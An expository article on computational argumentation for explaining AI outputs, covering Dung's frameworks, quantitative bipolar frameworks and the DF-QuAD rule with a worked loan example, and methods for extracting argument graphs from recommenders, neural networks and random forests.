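# Computational argumentation for explaining AI outputs with reasons for and against

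## What an argumentation framework is and how it scores a claim

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasons as nodes in a graph. An edge shows that one reason attacks or supports another. A fixed rule then uses the graph to compute which claims to accept, or how strong each one is. The field's founding paper dealt with logic and reasoning from incomplete information. Researchers now also use these graphs in explainable AI, the study of how to make AI outputs understandable to the people who must act on them.

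When a model gives an answer, such as refusing a loan or prescribing a drug, somebody must decide whether to accept it. To help them decide, the system usually offers a recommendation with an explanation attached. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, call this pattern "recommend-and-explain" and cite studies in which it made users fixate. Some relied too heavily on the recommendation and others dismissed it, in both cases without much deliberation. Following an AI when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is called *under-reliance*.

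The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, including a right to contest the decision. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that most AI systems make no provision for this. They call for *contestability*, meaning that a person can change an argument or a score and the output responds in the expected direction. Wording the explanation better will not meet this requirement, because it concerns how the system computes its answer.

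### Attacks only: Dung's framework

Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, supplied the basic definitions in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). He wanted a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The paper opens with a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says that I's government cannot negotiate with A's because A's government does not recognise it. A answers that I's government does not recognise A's either, so neither side can claim victory. I then adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition, and I wins if the exchange stops there.

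Dung reaches that verdict mechanically by ignoring the arguments' content. An *argumentation framework* is a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a relation that lists which argument attacks which. The definitions that follow use only these attacks.

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
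- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The *grounded extension*, or grounded set, is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

The grounded set sounds circular but is easy to compute. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, write the procedure for a finite graph in one line:

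$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = F(E_k), \qquad \text{stop when } E_{k+1} = E_k.$$

The empty set defends only the arguments that have no attackers, so the first pass adds those. Each later pass adds the arguments that the current set defends, until there are none left to add. In the quarrel, I's first argument and A's reply attack each other, and I's closing remark attacks A's reply. The first pass adds the closing remark because nothing attacks it. The second pass adds I's first argument because the closing remark attacks its only attacker, and the process then ends without adding A's reply.

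Every framework has exactly one grounded set, but that set can be empty. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from and the grounded set is empty. A bolder reasoner could adopt either argument, since each on its own forms an admissible set. The grounded set is the cautious choice because it leaves out arguments that are evenly matched.

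### Support and base scores

In a framework with only attacks, an argument can help a claim only by attacking its attackers. People also give reasons in favour of claims, so in 2005 Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex defined the *bipolar argumentation framework* (BAF), which adds a support relation. An argument cannot both attack and support the same target directly.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that when arguments are simply accepted or rejected, a bipolar framework can be translated into an equivalent framework with attacks alone, under the two readings of support that have received most attention. Under those readings, supports make knowledge easier to write down but don't expand what a framework can express.

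A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF) consists of arguments, attacks, supports, and a function $\tau$ that gives every argument a *base score*, usually between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before counting its attackers and supporters. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that computes a final *strength* $\sigma$ for each argument from the whole graph. A strength of 0 means total rejection, 1 means total acceptance, and the values between are degrees of acceptance.

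These numbers are mostly not probabilities, although they look like them. Alfano and colleagues distinguish the QBAF from the probabilistic argumentation framework, whose final value is the probability that an argument is accepted and can be very hard to compute. The formula that produces a QBAF strength does not by itself make the result a probability. The meaning of a base score also depends on who sets it. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) offers two readings, initial credence in an argument or its importance. These can differ, since a lender may be certain that an applicant missed a payment and still think it a small matter. The definition of a QBAF does not fix the base scores either. In the metadata system of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), for instance, an assessor has to assign one to every argument before scoring can start. The assessor might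 be a person, a trained classifier or, in more recent work, the language model that wrote the arguments.

The meaning of a node is not fully settled. In Dung's theory, each node is an argument, which ordinarily means a conclusion together with the reasons for it. Prakken (2021) observes that applications increasingly treat nodes as plain statements that can be true or false, and asks authors to say which meaning they intend, because one cannot judge a scoring rule without knowing what it scores. In the loan example below, the nodes are statements.

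### The DF-QuAD rule

The gradual semantics that researchers use most with language models is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It comes from engineering design. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, built it for decisions in which several parties hold conflicting views and nobody has complete information. DF-QuAD removes the sudden jumps in strength that could occur under an earlier rule, QuAD. Under QuAD, an option with very strong attackers and no supporter could have strength 0, and adding one weak supporter could abruptly raise it to a comparatively high value. Rago and colleagues allow that such jumps may suit some applications.

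The rule has two steps. Take an argument with base score $\tau$, attackers with strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and supporters with strengths $v'_1, \dots, v'_m$. The attackers combine into one number, and the supporters separately into another:

$$v_a = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i), \qquad v_s = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - v'_j).$$

A side with no arguments counts as 0. The difference between the two sides then moves the base score, down towards 0 if the attackers are ahead and up towards 1 if the supporters are:

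$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau - \tau\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s, \\ \tau + (1 - \tau)\,(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a. \end{cases}$$

The product keeps each side's combined strength between 0 and 1. Two supporters with strengths 0.8 and 0.5 combine to $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ rather than 1.3, because each further supporter closes only part of the remaining gap to 1. The second step also keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the supporters' combined strength exceeds the attackers' by 0.4, the score moves 40 percent of the way from the base score to 1. If the two sides are equal, the base score does not change.

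The formula uses the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, which may have attackers and supporters of their own. The computation therefore starts at the *leaves*, the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, and works towards the claim. A leaf's strength is its base score. In a graph without cycles, one pass is enough, and the computation time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

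In their 2016 work, Rago and colleagues give the example of deciding how to control a room's ventilation. One argument supporting an automatic building system is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack it: user controls are already simple, elderly occupants who struggle will probably have carers, and the building's target market is young professionals. With every base score at 0.5, the three attacks have a combined strength of 0.875 and reduce the supporting argument's score to about 0.06. The automatic system still scores roughly 0.77 because nothing attacks its other supporting argument, that it saves energy. User control has one supporting and one attacking argument of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5. QuAD and DF-QuAD give the same figures.

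Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that if one argument on a side has strength 1, the product gives that side a combined value of 1, however strong or weak its other arguments are. Assessors who give scores of 1 freely will therefore make much of the rest of the graph irrelevant. DF-QuAD is also only one of several gradual semantics, and the choice among them can change a claim's score. Alfano and colleagues report a debate of four arguments whose main claim scores 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.41 under a rival.

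### A loan application, scored

Suppose a lender has to judge the claim "this applicant will repay" and starts from a neutral score of 0.5. The applicant has a steady income (S), which supports the claim, but has a record of missed payments (A), which attack the claim. The applicant replies that the missed payments were a bank error (B), which attacks A, not the claim itself.

| Argument | Relation | Base score | Strength under DF-QuAD |
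|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: this applicant will repay | none | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| S: steady income | supports the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A: missed payments | attacks the claim | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B: the missed payments were a bank error | attacks A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

S and B are leaves and keep their base scores. A has one attacker of strength 0.5 and no supporter, so it loses half its score: $0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The claim now has support of 0.8 against an attack of 0.3. The supporters lead by 0.5, and the claim moves half of the way from 0.5 to 1:

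$$0.5 + (1 - 0.5) \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.75.$$

If B is removed, A keeps its full 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.2, and the claim scores 0.60. The bank error therefore adds 0.15 to the claim's score in the applicant's favor. A loan officer can see where that 0.15 comes from and can dispute it. If the bank has confirmed its mistake in writing, the officer might raise B from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers A to 0.06 and raises the claim to 0.87. This is a small example of contestability, because the officer changes one number and the claim's score moves in the direction anyone would expect.

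We can also score the same graph by Dung's method after deleting the support edge. Two attacks remain, B on A and A on the claim. S and B have no attackers, so both enter the grounded set on the first pass. B attacks A, the claim's only attacker, so the claim enters on the second pass. The grounded set contains S, B and the claim, and A is out. The claim stands under both methods in this version of the case.

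The two methods give different results once B is removed. The grounded set is then S and A, and the claim is rejected because A attacks it and nothing attacks A. The steady income, S, is accepted but doesn't affect the claim, because without its edge it is an isolated node. DF-QuAD gives the claim a score of 0.60, which a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept. The methods also treat B differently. In Dung's framework any unanswered attack defeats its target, so a flimsy excuse about the bank would defeat A as completely as a signed letter would. Under DF-QuAD, a flimsy excuse with a score of 0.1 reduces A's score by only a tenth.

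All-or-nothing acceptance suits cases where a good objection defeats a claim outright, as when a document proves to be a forgery, while degrees of acceptance suit cases where considerations accumulate. Researchers who work with language models currently use both. Han and colleagues, for example, apply DF-QuAD to judge the outcome of debates and the grounded set to sort retrieved evidence that conflicts.

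### Pro and con arguments

B counts in the applicant's favour even though it does not support the claim. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) classifies arguments by the number of attacks on the path from the argument to the claim. An argument is a *pro argument* if that number is even and a *con argument* if it is odd. S has zero attacks on its path and B has two, so both are pro. A has one, so it is con.

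An argument that can reach the claim by more than one path can be both pro and con. For example, if the applicant spent last year on a temporary posting abroad, that would weaken the argument that their income is steady (one attack on the path, so con), but it would also make an error over foreign transfers more likely (a support followed by two attacks, so pro). Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* by allowing only trees, in which every argument has a single path to the claim.

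The pro and con labels are useful only if they match how the scores behave, as they do in DF-QuAD. Rago, Li and Toni consider two parties who take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph. They prove that if a party's score for the claim has gone up after a turn, that turn must have added a new pro argument, and if the score has gone down, it must have added a new con argument. The converse is not guaranteed, since a new pro argument does not always raise the score, for example when the supporters' combined strength is already at its maximum.

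A worked example in the same paper shows how much a claim's score depends on the base scores. A machine and a human score one claim with DF-QuAD. Both have the same attacker and the same supporter, but each also has arguments that the other lacks, and their base scores differ. The machine's score is 0.336 and the human's is 0.712, on opposite sides of 0.5. The machine then shares an argument that strengthens the attacker. If the human gives this argument a base score of 0.2, the human's score for the claim falls to 0.648 and the disagreement persists. If the human gives it 1, the score falls to 0.432, so both scores are below 0.5 and the two agree. The argument's text and its place in the graph are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come only from how much the human trusts it.

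### How a graph differs from a list of features

Most people who have seen an explanation of a model's output have seen a *feature attribution*. For a single output, methods such as SHAP and LIME give each input feature a number for how far it pushed that output up or down. For the loan, the list might show income with a plus sign and missed payments with a minus. In their survey *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) point out that such methods are already argumentative in a loose sense, since they connect inputs to an output by weighted positive and negative links. One could draw the list as a graph in which every edge runs directly from a feature to the claim.

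An argument graph can include reasons about other reasons, which a flat list cannot. B, the bank error, is one such reason because it bears on A, the missed payments. A flat list would either omit the bank error or show it as a separate point in the claim's favour, so a reader could not tell that it matters only because of the missed payments. The graph shows this dependence, and the scores reflect it. Without A, the claim scores 0.9 whether or not B is present.

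Leofante and colleagues make a similar point with a lending model that has three rules. An applicant with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed; continuously employed applicants get the loan; others do not. If an applicant's breaks were for parental leave, a feature attribution would single out the breaks, and the applicant could object to that. An explanation that includes the rules would show that the rejection depends on the definition of continuous employment, and the applicant could then object that this definition is biased against parents. A regulator could make the same objection without a particular applicant in mind. The example uses rules where an argument graph would use attacks and supports, but in both cases people can dispute only the steps they can see.

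Rago, Li and Toni add that attributions are static. A user who thinks a feature should have counted the other way cannot add that objection to an attribution, but can add it to a graph as a new node, which changes the score. This is true of attributions as people normally encounter them. However, the change is in the graph's score, and whether the model's answer also changes depends on how the graph and the model are related.

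### Explanations made afterwards and explanations that do the work

A *post-hoc explanation* is made for a model that computes its output without using the explanation. An *intrinsic explanation* is what the output is computed from. If a neural network refuses the loan and a second program then draws the graph of S, A and B to explain the refusal, the graph is post-hoc, and removing A from it doesn't change the network's output. If the lender's system instead builds the graph, runs DF-QuAD on it and lends whenever the claim's score reaches 0.5, the graph is intrinsic, and removing A changes what the system computes.

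Čyras and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations further. A *complete* post-hoc explanation rests on an exact correspondence between the model and the graph. In one of their examples, a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. Each possible assignment becomes an argument, attacks encode the constraints, and an inefficient schedule corresponds exactly to a set of arguments that is not conflict-free. The attack within that set shows which two jobs to swap. An *approximate* post-hoc explanation uses a graph that captures only part of what the model does, as when researchers extract rules from a set of neural networks and use the rules as arguments. They concede that the boundaries are blurry and that some methods are hybrids. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still sorts the field by this division.

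The distinction matters for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. An approximate graph can be unfaithful because it leaves out the part that mattered. Yin and colleagues hold that intrinsic explanations are faithful by definition, and Freedman and colleagues compare them to the rules of a decision tree, which explain the tree's output because they compute it. This is hard to dispute for the step from graph to score, but it does not cover where the arguments and their base scores came from. If a language model supplied them, the graph faithfully explains how the final score was calculated, but not why the model rated the missed payments at 0.6.

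### Uses and disputes

Researchers use these graphs to explain AI outputs in two main ways. Some extract reasons for and against an output from the inner workings of an existing model. Others have a language model write arguments for and against a claim, score them, and compute the answer with a rule such as DF-QuAD. Critics of the recommend-and-explain pattern doubt that people always need an answer from the machine and propose *evaluative AI*, decision support that shows the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. Yin and colleagues propose building it on a QBAF, which would rank the options and let a user challenge any piece of evidence behind the ranking.

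Explaining AI outputs with arguments raises four disputes. The first is whether the arguments shown are faithful, meaning that they are the reasons for the output and not only a plausible story about it. The second is how far an explanation depends on the scoring rule, which the designer chooses and the graph does not determine. The third is how much accuracy is lost by computing answers from arguments instead of letting the model answer directly. The fourth is whether people who see such explanations judge AI outputs any better. Researchers wrote little about this for a long time, and Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, call the lack of user studies a crucial gap.

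## Extracting supporting and attacking reasons from a trained model

Suppose a bank has a loan model that predicts well. Replacing it with a system that computes its answers from arguments would mean testing and approving a new model, which might predict worse. Researchers can instead extract an argument graph from the existing model's inner workings and use the graph to explain its outputs. This doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same.

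A graph, unlike a flat list of features, can also show how inputs work together. A standard small example is exclusive or (XOR), a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the four possible input pairs, neither input has any effect, because changing the second input from 0 to 1 raises the output when the first is 0 and lowers it by as much when the first is 1. Explaining one case at a time helps only a little. If SHAP measures the pair (0, 1) against the average output of 0.5, it gives each input 0.25. For (1, 1) it gives each input −0.25. Both lists are correct, but neither shows that the second input raises the output only when the first is 0. A graph can show this with one intermediate node that the second input supports and the first attacks, and another node with the signs swapped. In *SpArX*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) extracted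 such a graph from a small network trained on XOR.

Larger networks also have internal activity that nobody could infer from their inputs and outputs. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) made pairs of similar inputs for three neural networks, for example by adding noise to an image or changing one entry in a table row. They kept the pairs for which the predicted probability changed by less than 5 percent, but activity in the middle of the networks still differed by an average of 19 to 41 percent. An explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect this difference. An applicant who wants to know what to change on a form may need only the inputs, but an engineer looking for a fault needs to know what happened in between.

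### The recipe

Albini and colleagues set out a general procedure for neural networks, and with small changes it describes the other extractions too. The designer makes four decisions:

1. *What counts as an argument.* It can be an input feature, a neuron, a group of neurons, a rule or an item in a catalogue. The output to be explained is the claim.
2. *The sign of each relation.* If one part of the model pushes another part up, the edge between them is a support. If it pushes it down, the edge is an attack.
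3. *Where the strengths come from.* The model has already computed many numbers, such as activations or predicted ratings, and the designer picks some of them to serve as strengths.
4. *Which properties the strengths must have.* At a minimum, attackers should weaken their target and supporters should strengthen it. If they don't, the labels mislead, and the designer has to revise an earlier decision.

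Extraction reverses the order used in the loan example, where the base scores and edges came first and DF-QuAD computed the strengths from them. In extraction, the strengths usually exist already, and the designer looks for attacks and supports that explain them.

Albini and colleagues use two main checks. *Dialectical monotonicity* is the minimum requirement in step 4. *Additive monotonicity* is stricter, and demands that an argument's strength equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers:

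$$\sigma(a) = \sum_{b \text{ supports } a} \sigma(b) \;-\; \sum_{b \text{ attacks } a} \sigma(b).$$

A proposed graph can fail these checks. In the toy network, the strength of an argument is the size of a neuron's activation. With tanh, a common S-shaped activation function, this choice passes the first check but fails the second because it ignores the weights on the connections. Several different graphs of the same model can also pass both checks, depending on which layers the designer includes and which numbers serve as strengths.

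### Recommender systems

In 2018 Antonio Rago, Oana Cocarascu and Francesca Toni applied the idea to a recommender system. As Čyras and colleagues describe it, the system predicts a user's ratings partly from other users' ratings (*collaborative filtering*) and partly from the connections between items and their aspects, such as a film and its genre or actors. Ratings spread along these connections, so a good rating for one film affects the prediction for its director and then for the director's other films.

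The items and aspects become the arguments, and the predicted ratings become their strengths. A connection is an attack or a support depending on its effect on the predicted rating. If the system predicts that a user likes a film's director but dislikes its genre, the director supports recommending the film and the genre attacks it. The 2018 version also has a third relation, which pulls a rating towards the neutral middle of the scale, as an aspect the user is indifferent to might do. Rago, Cocarascu and Toni include a connection in the graph only if the resulting strengths satisfy the properties they set in advance, so the graph approximates how ratings spread and leaves out some of the process.

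A 2020 version by Rago and others uses only attack and support and offers more kinds of explanation. In 2021, Rago and co-authors used argumentation to structure the feedback that users give a recommender, as Rago and colleagues mention in their 2024 survey. With feedback, the graph does more than explain, because a user who objects to the point about the director can affect what the system recommends next.

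Some ranking systems allow exact extraction. Čyras and colleagues give the example of PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them. The arguments are the pages and the links, and the strength of a page is its PageRank score. A page divides its score among its outgoing links, so each link reduces the share left for the others, and the graph represents this as attacks between the links.

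Recommenders and web pages are convenient because every node already has a meaning, such as a film or a director, and a predicted rating is easy to read as a degree of acceptance. The hidden neurons of a neural network have no predefined meaning, and their activations are numbers with no obvious interpretation.

### Deep Argumentative Explanations

Albini and colleagues call their explanations "deep" because they include a level between the input and the output. Their most detailed example is a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The network takes up to 150 words, and its middle layer has 20 *filters*, small detectors that each respond to certain runs of two to four words. The words, the filters and the predicted topic form the three levels of the graph.

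The signs and strengths come from an existing method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP starts with the score of the predicted topic and passes it backwards through the network, giving each neuron a positive or negative share. A filter with a positive share supports the topic and one with a negative share attacks it. LRP then divides each filter's share among the words in the same way. With strengths defined by the sizes of these shares, the graph passes both checks.

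A word that affects three filters appears as three separate arguments, which keeps the graph a tree. This also separates opposing effects. For example, the word "bank" might support a filter that responds to finance and attack one that responds to rivers. A flat list would add the two effects, and if they were about equal in size, the word would seem not to matter.

The graph for one short business article had 73 arguments, too many for most readers. Albini and colleagues therefore show only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers, and let users click on one to see the words behind it. To give the filters some meaning, they show each filter as a word cloud of the phrases from the training texts that activate it most.

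Albini and colleagues made quite different decisions for VGG16, an image classifier. The arguments are pixels, the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, and the predicted object. The strengths come from Grad-CAM, a method that finds the image regions that favour a prediction. One graph for a picture of an electric guitar had almost 1.5 million arguments, but the user sees only eight filters and a map of the pixels behind whichever filter they select. All the edges are supports. The researchers left out attacks for simplicity and because they saw no natural role for them in this task. The guitar explanation therefore contains no reasons against the prediction, but this doesn't show that nothing in the network counted against it.

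The third example is a small network that predicts whether a person will reoffend, trained on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records that researchers often use to study bias. For this network, the designers added a relation called *critical support*. One neuron critically supports another if the second is active but would not be without the first one's contribution. If the input for race critically supported a neuron that drove the prediction, the graph would show this, whereas an ordinary support edge would show only that race had pushed the neuron towards being active.

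The computation is fast once the setup is complete. A single explanation took from under a millisecond for the COMPAS network to 4.35 seconds for VGG16, although preparing the pictures of VGG16's filters took over two and a half hours.

Albini and colleagues also tested the news explanations on 72 people, few of whom had any expertise in machine learning. In over 97 percent of answers, participants shown only a filter's word cloud chose a topic that the filter strongly supported. They found it harder to match a phrase to the right word cloud, getting 65.5 percent correct, where guessing would give 25 percent. Participants felt that the graphs gave them more insight into the network than LIME or SHAP did. These results are encouraging evidence that people can read the graphs. But the test used only articles for which the network's confidence was above 95 percent, so it provides little evidence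 about cases where the network is unsure, which is when people most need an explanation.

One weakness of this approach is that it takes its strengths from LRP. Ayoobi and colleagues object that explanations built on LRP rest on an approximation of the network, which makes their faithfulness hard to establish. The strengths in the news graph add up to the score because LRP divides the score that way. Another attribution method could divide the same score differently and produce different attackers and supporters, whose strengths might add up just as well.

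### Random forests and decision trees

A *decision tree* classifies a case by applying a series of tests to it, and a *random forest* combines the predictions of many such trees. People can read a small tree, but they usually can't read a forest of several hundred, even though every step in it is an explicit rule.

*Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) turns a random forest into a bipolar framework without base scores. According to the survey by Rago and colleagues, the framework's arguments represent the possible values of each feature, the rules in the trees, and the classes. Attacks run between features, from features to rules, and from rules to classes, while supports run only from rules to classes.

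Suppose a forest of decision trees predicts loan repayment, and one tree contains the rule "if an applicant has steady income and no missed payments, they will repay". The rule supports the class "will repay" and attacks "will default". The feature value "has missed payments" attacks the rule, since the rule cannot apply to such an applicant. It also attacks the value "has no missed payments", because an applicant cannot have both.

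Potyka, Yin and Toni then ask which sets of arguments can be accepted together, using a version of Dung's acceptance conditions adapted to include support. They prove that these sets correspond to the forest's possible classification decisions. The graph can therefore be used to find sufficient and necessary reasons for a class, which a list of feature weights does not provide. A *sufficient* reason is a group of feature values that guarantees a class whatever the other values are. A *necessary* reason is one without which the class is impossible. For instance, an applicant could learn that a steady income and a clean payment record are enough for approval, or that no one with a missed payment can get a loan.

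Finding such reasons takes a lot of computation because it requires searching through combinations of feature values. Potyka and colleagues therefore encode the graph as a *Markov network*, a probability model over the combinations, and use an algorithm that finds approximate answers. The reasons a user gets may therefore be approximate, even though the graph represents the forest's decisions exactly. The researchers tried the method on three small standard datasets, including one on mushrooms.

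*A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (Rizzo and Longo, 2023) first translates a single decision tree into a graph of arguments connected only by attacks. A branch that ends in a decision becomes an argument for that decision. Any other branch becomes an argument with no conclusion, which only attacks the arguments that its answer rules out. The grounded set gives the same predictions as the tree. Rizzo and Longo then shrink the graph by merging arguments, joining their conditions with "and" and "or". This leaves fewer nodes and attacks, but the conditions inside each node get longer. They measured size and accuracy but did not test whether people find the smaller graphs easier to understand.

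Other researchers, working without access to the model's internals, learn if-then rules from its inputs and predictions and treat conflicting rules as arguments that attack each other. This works with any classifier, but the rules describe only what the model predicts, which defeats much of the purpose of extraction. In one such 2022 study, which Rago and colleagues summarise, Vilone and Longo produced explanations of neural networks that were simpler than decision trees but less faithful.

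### A neural network as an argument graph

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) shows that a *multilayer perceptron* is already a QBAF if edges can have weights, so no approximation is necessary. A multilayer perceptron is a common kind of network in which neurons form layers and signals travel in one direction, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output.

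Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds the results together, and adds a constant called the *bias*. It then passes the total through an *activation function*. Potyka concentrates on the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Now read the neuron as an argument. A connection with a positive weight is a support and one with a negative weight is an attack. The bias $b$ determines the base score, which is $\beta = \varphi(b)$, the value the neuron would output if nothing reached it. The argument's strength is then

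$$\sigma = \varphi\!\left( \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} + \sum_i w_i\, s_i \right),$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th attacker or supporter and $w_i$ is the weight of its edge. The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias, so this is the neuron's own formula in another notation.

For example, an output neuron for "this applicant will repay" might have a bias of 0.5. Steady income has the value 0.8 and a weight of 2, and missed payments have the value 0.6 and a weight of −3.

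| In the network | In the QBAF | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument | "This applicant will repay" |
| Input value | Base score of a leaf | Income 0.8, missed payments 0.6 |
| Positive weight | Support | Income, weight 2 |
| Negative weight | Attack | Missed payments, weight −3 |
| Bias | Base score | 0.5 becomes 0.622 |
| Output | Strength | 0.574 |

The network computes $2 \times 0.8 - 3 \times 0.6 = -0.2$, adds the bias to get 0.3, and outputs $\varphi(0.3) = 0.574$. In the argumentative reading, the claim's strength starts at 0.622 and drops to 0.574 because the attack slightly outweighs the support. Without the missed payments, it would be 0.891.

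The extracted graph matches the network only if it is scored by the network's own rule. If it is scored with an off-the-shelf semantics, it no longer describes that network. DF-QuAD, for example, has no edge weights, so it would compare the support of 0.8 with the attack of 0.6 and, because the support is stronger, *raise* the claim from 0.622 to 0.698.

With more layers, the strengths of one layer feed into the next, and scoring the graph from the leaves to the claim takes exactly the same steps as running the network. Potyka also extends the rule to graphs with cycles, which feed-forward networks never contain. The strengths in these graphs have to be updated repeatedly until they settle, which they are certain to do if the largest edge weight times the largest number of incoming edges is below 4. In one example where this product is 4.2, the strengths end up alternating between two states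 forever.

Potyka tested the network's formula as a scoring rule for arguments against fourteen properties proposed for gradual semantics, such as that adding an attacker should never strengthen an argument, and that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out. The formula has all of them, with one small exception for arguments whose base score is exactly 0 or 1. It does better than DF-QuAD, which was designed to score arguments. Potyka stated these properties for graphs in which every weight is 1 or −1, so some need rewording for trained weights. For example, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength no longer cancel out if the supporter's edge has weight 2 and the attacker's has weight −3.

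An exact match between the graph and the network also affects how decisions can be contested. Changing a base score means changing a bias in the network, which changes the network's output. But the bias applies to every applicant, so a correction made for one person would alter the decisions for everyone else.

Potyka writes that, from the point of view of machine learning, the connection "does not seem immediately helpful", because the networks remain too large and dense to understand. Even a modest fully connected network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and two outputs has 4,100 connections, each of which becomes an attack or support in its argument graph. The hidden neurons are also arguments only in Dung's abstract sense. They attack and support other arguments, but they are not reasons that a person could agree or disagree with.

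### Merging neurons that behave alike

SpArX, short for "sparse argumentative explanations", deals with the size problem. Networks often contain many neurons that do nearly the same job, so Ayoobi and colleagues merge these into one before drawing the graph. The method has five steps:

1. Run a dataset through the trained network and record the output of every hidden neuron for every example.
2. Measure how differently two neurons $i$ and $j$ in the same layer behave, where $o_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for example $x$:
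$$\delta(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_x \big(o_i(x) - o_j(x)\big)^2}.$$
3. Sort the neurons of each layer into clusters with a standard algorithm such as K-means, which puts neurons with similar outputs together. The user decides how many clusters to keep.
4. Replace each cluster with a single neuron.
5. Translate the smaller network into an argument graph by Potyka's mapping.

Step 4 needs new biases and weights. The bias of a merged neuron is the average of the biases in its cluster. The weight from cluster $C_1$ to cluster $C_2$ is

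$$w_{C_1 \to C_2} = \frac{1}{|C_2|} \sum_{i \in C_1} \sum_{j \in C_2} w_{i \to j}.$$

The formula adds up the outgoing weights of the neurons in a cluster and averages their incoming weights. Suppose two neurons always output the same value and send it to the same neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.7. A single neuron that replaces both must use a weight of 1.2 to have the same effect. The incoming weights are averaged because the merged neuron should behave like a typical member of its cluster.

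The XOR network has four hidden neurons, with these outputs:

| Input pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 3 respond only to (0, 1) and are 0.1 apart. Neurons 2 and 4 respond only to (1, 0) and are 0.8 apart. Neurons 1 and 2 are 2.9 apart. With two clusters, K-means groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The resulting graph has the two intermediate arguments needed for XOR, "second input without the first" and "first input without the second", and both support the output.

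Merging neurons loses some information. Neurons 2 and 4 output 2.3 and 1.5 for the same input, and the neuron that replaces them outputs about 1.9. If the original two were connected to the output with very different weights, the prediction would shift. Most compression methods retrain the smaller network to correct these errors. Ayoobi and colleagues deliberately don't retrain, because that would produce a different model and they want to explain the original one.

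The formula above yields a *global* explanation, which covers the network's behaviour on all inputs. For a *local* explanation of one prediction, SpArX, like LIME, generates random variations of the input and gives more weight to the closer ones. It then recalculates the edge weights so that each merged neuron passes on roughly what the original neurons did for those inputs. The clusters stay the same, but the edges between them can differ between predictions.

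Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the global version with a COMPAS network that has 20 hidden neurons. Reducing this number by 85 percent leaves three neurons. One attacks the prediction that the person will reoffend within two years, and the other two support it. Two input features, "ten or more prior offences" and `is_recid`, raise the prediction in two ways, by attacking the attacking neuron and by supporting one of the supporting neurons. Only the feature `is_violent_recid` supports the remaining neuron.

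Ayoobi and colleagues interpret this as showing that people with violent recidivism are likely to reoffend, and note that it holds for every such person in the data. But judging by their names, `is_recid` and `is_violent_recid` record whether the person went on to reoffend, which is nearly what the network has to predict. If so, the graph shows a fault in how the model was trained. That would demonstrate the value of extraction, because a person who knows the data can spot the problem from a graph this small.

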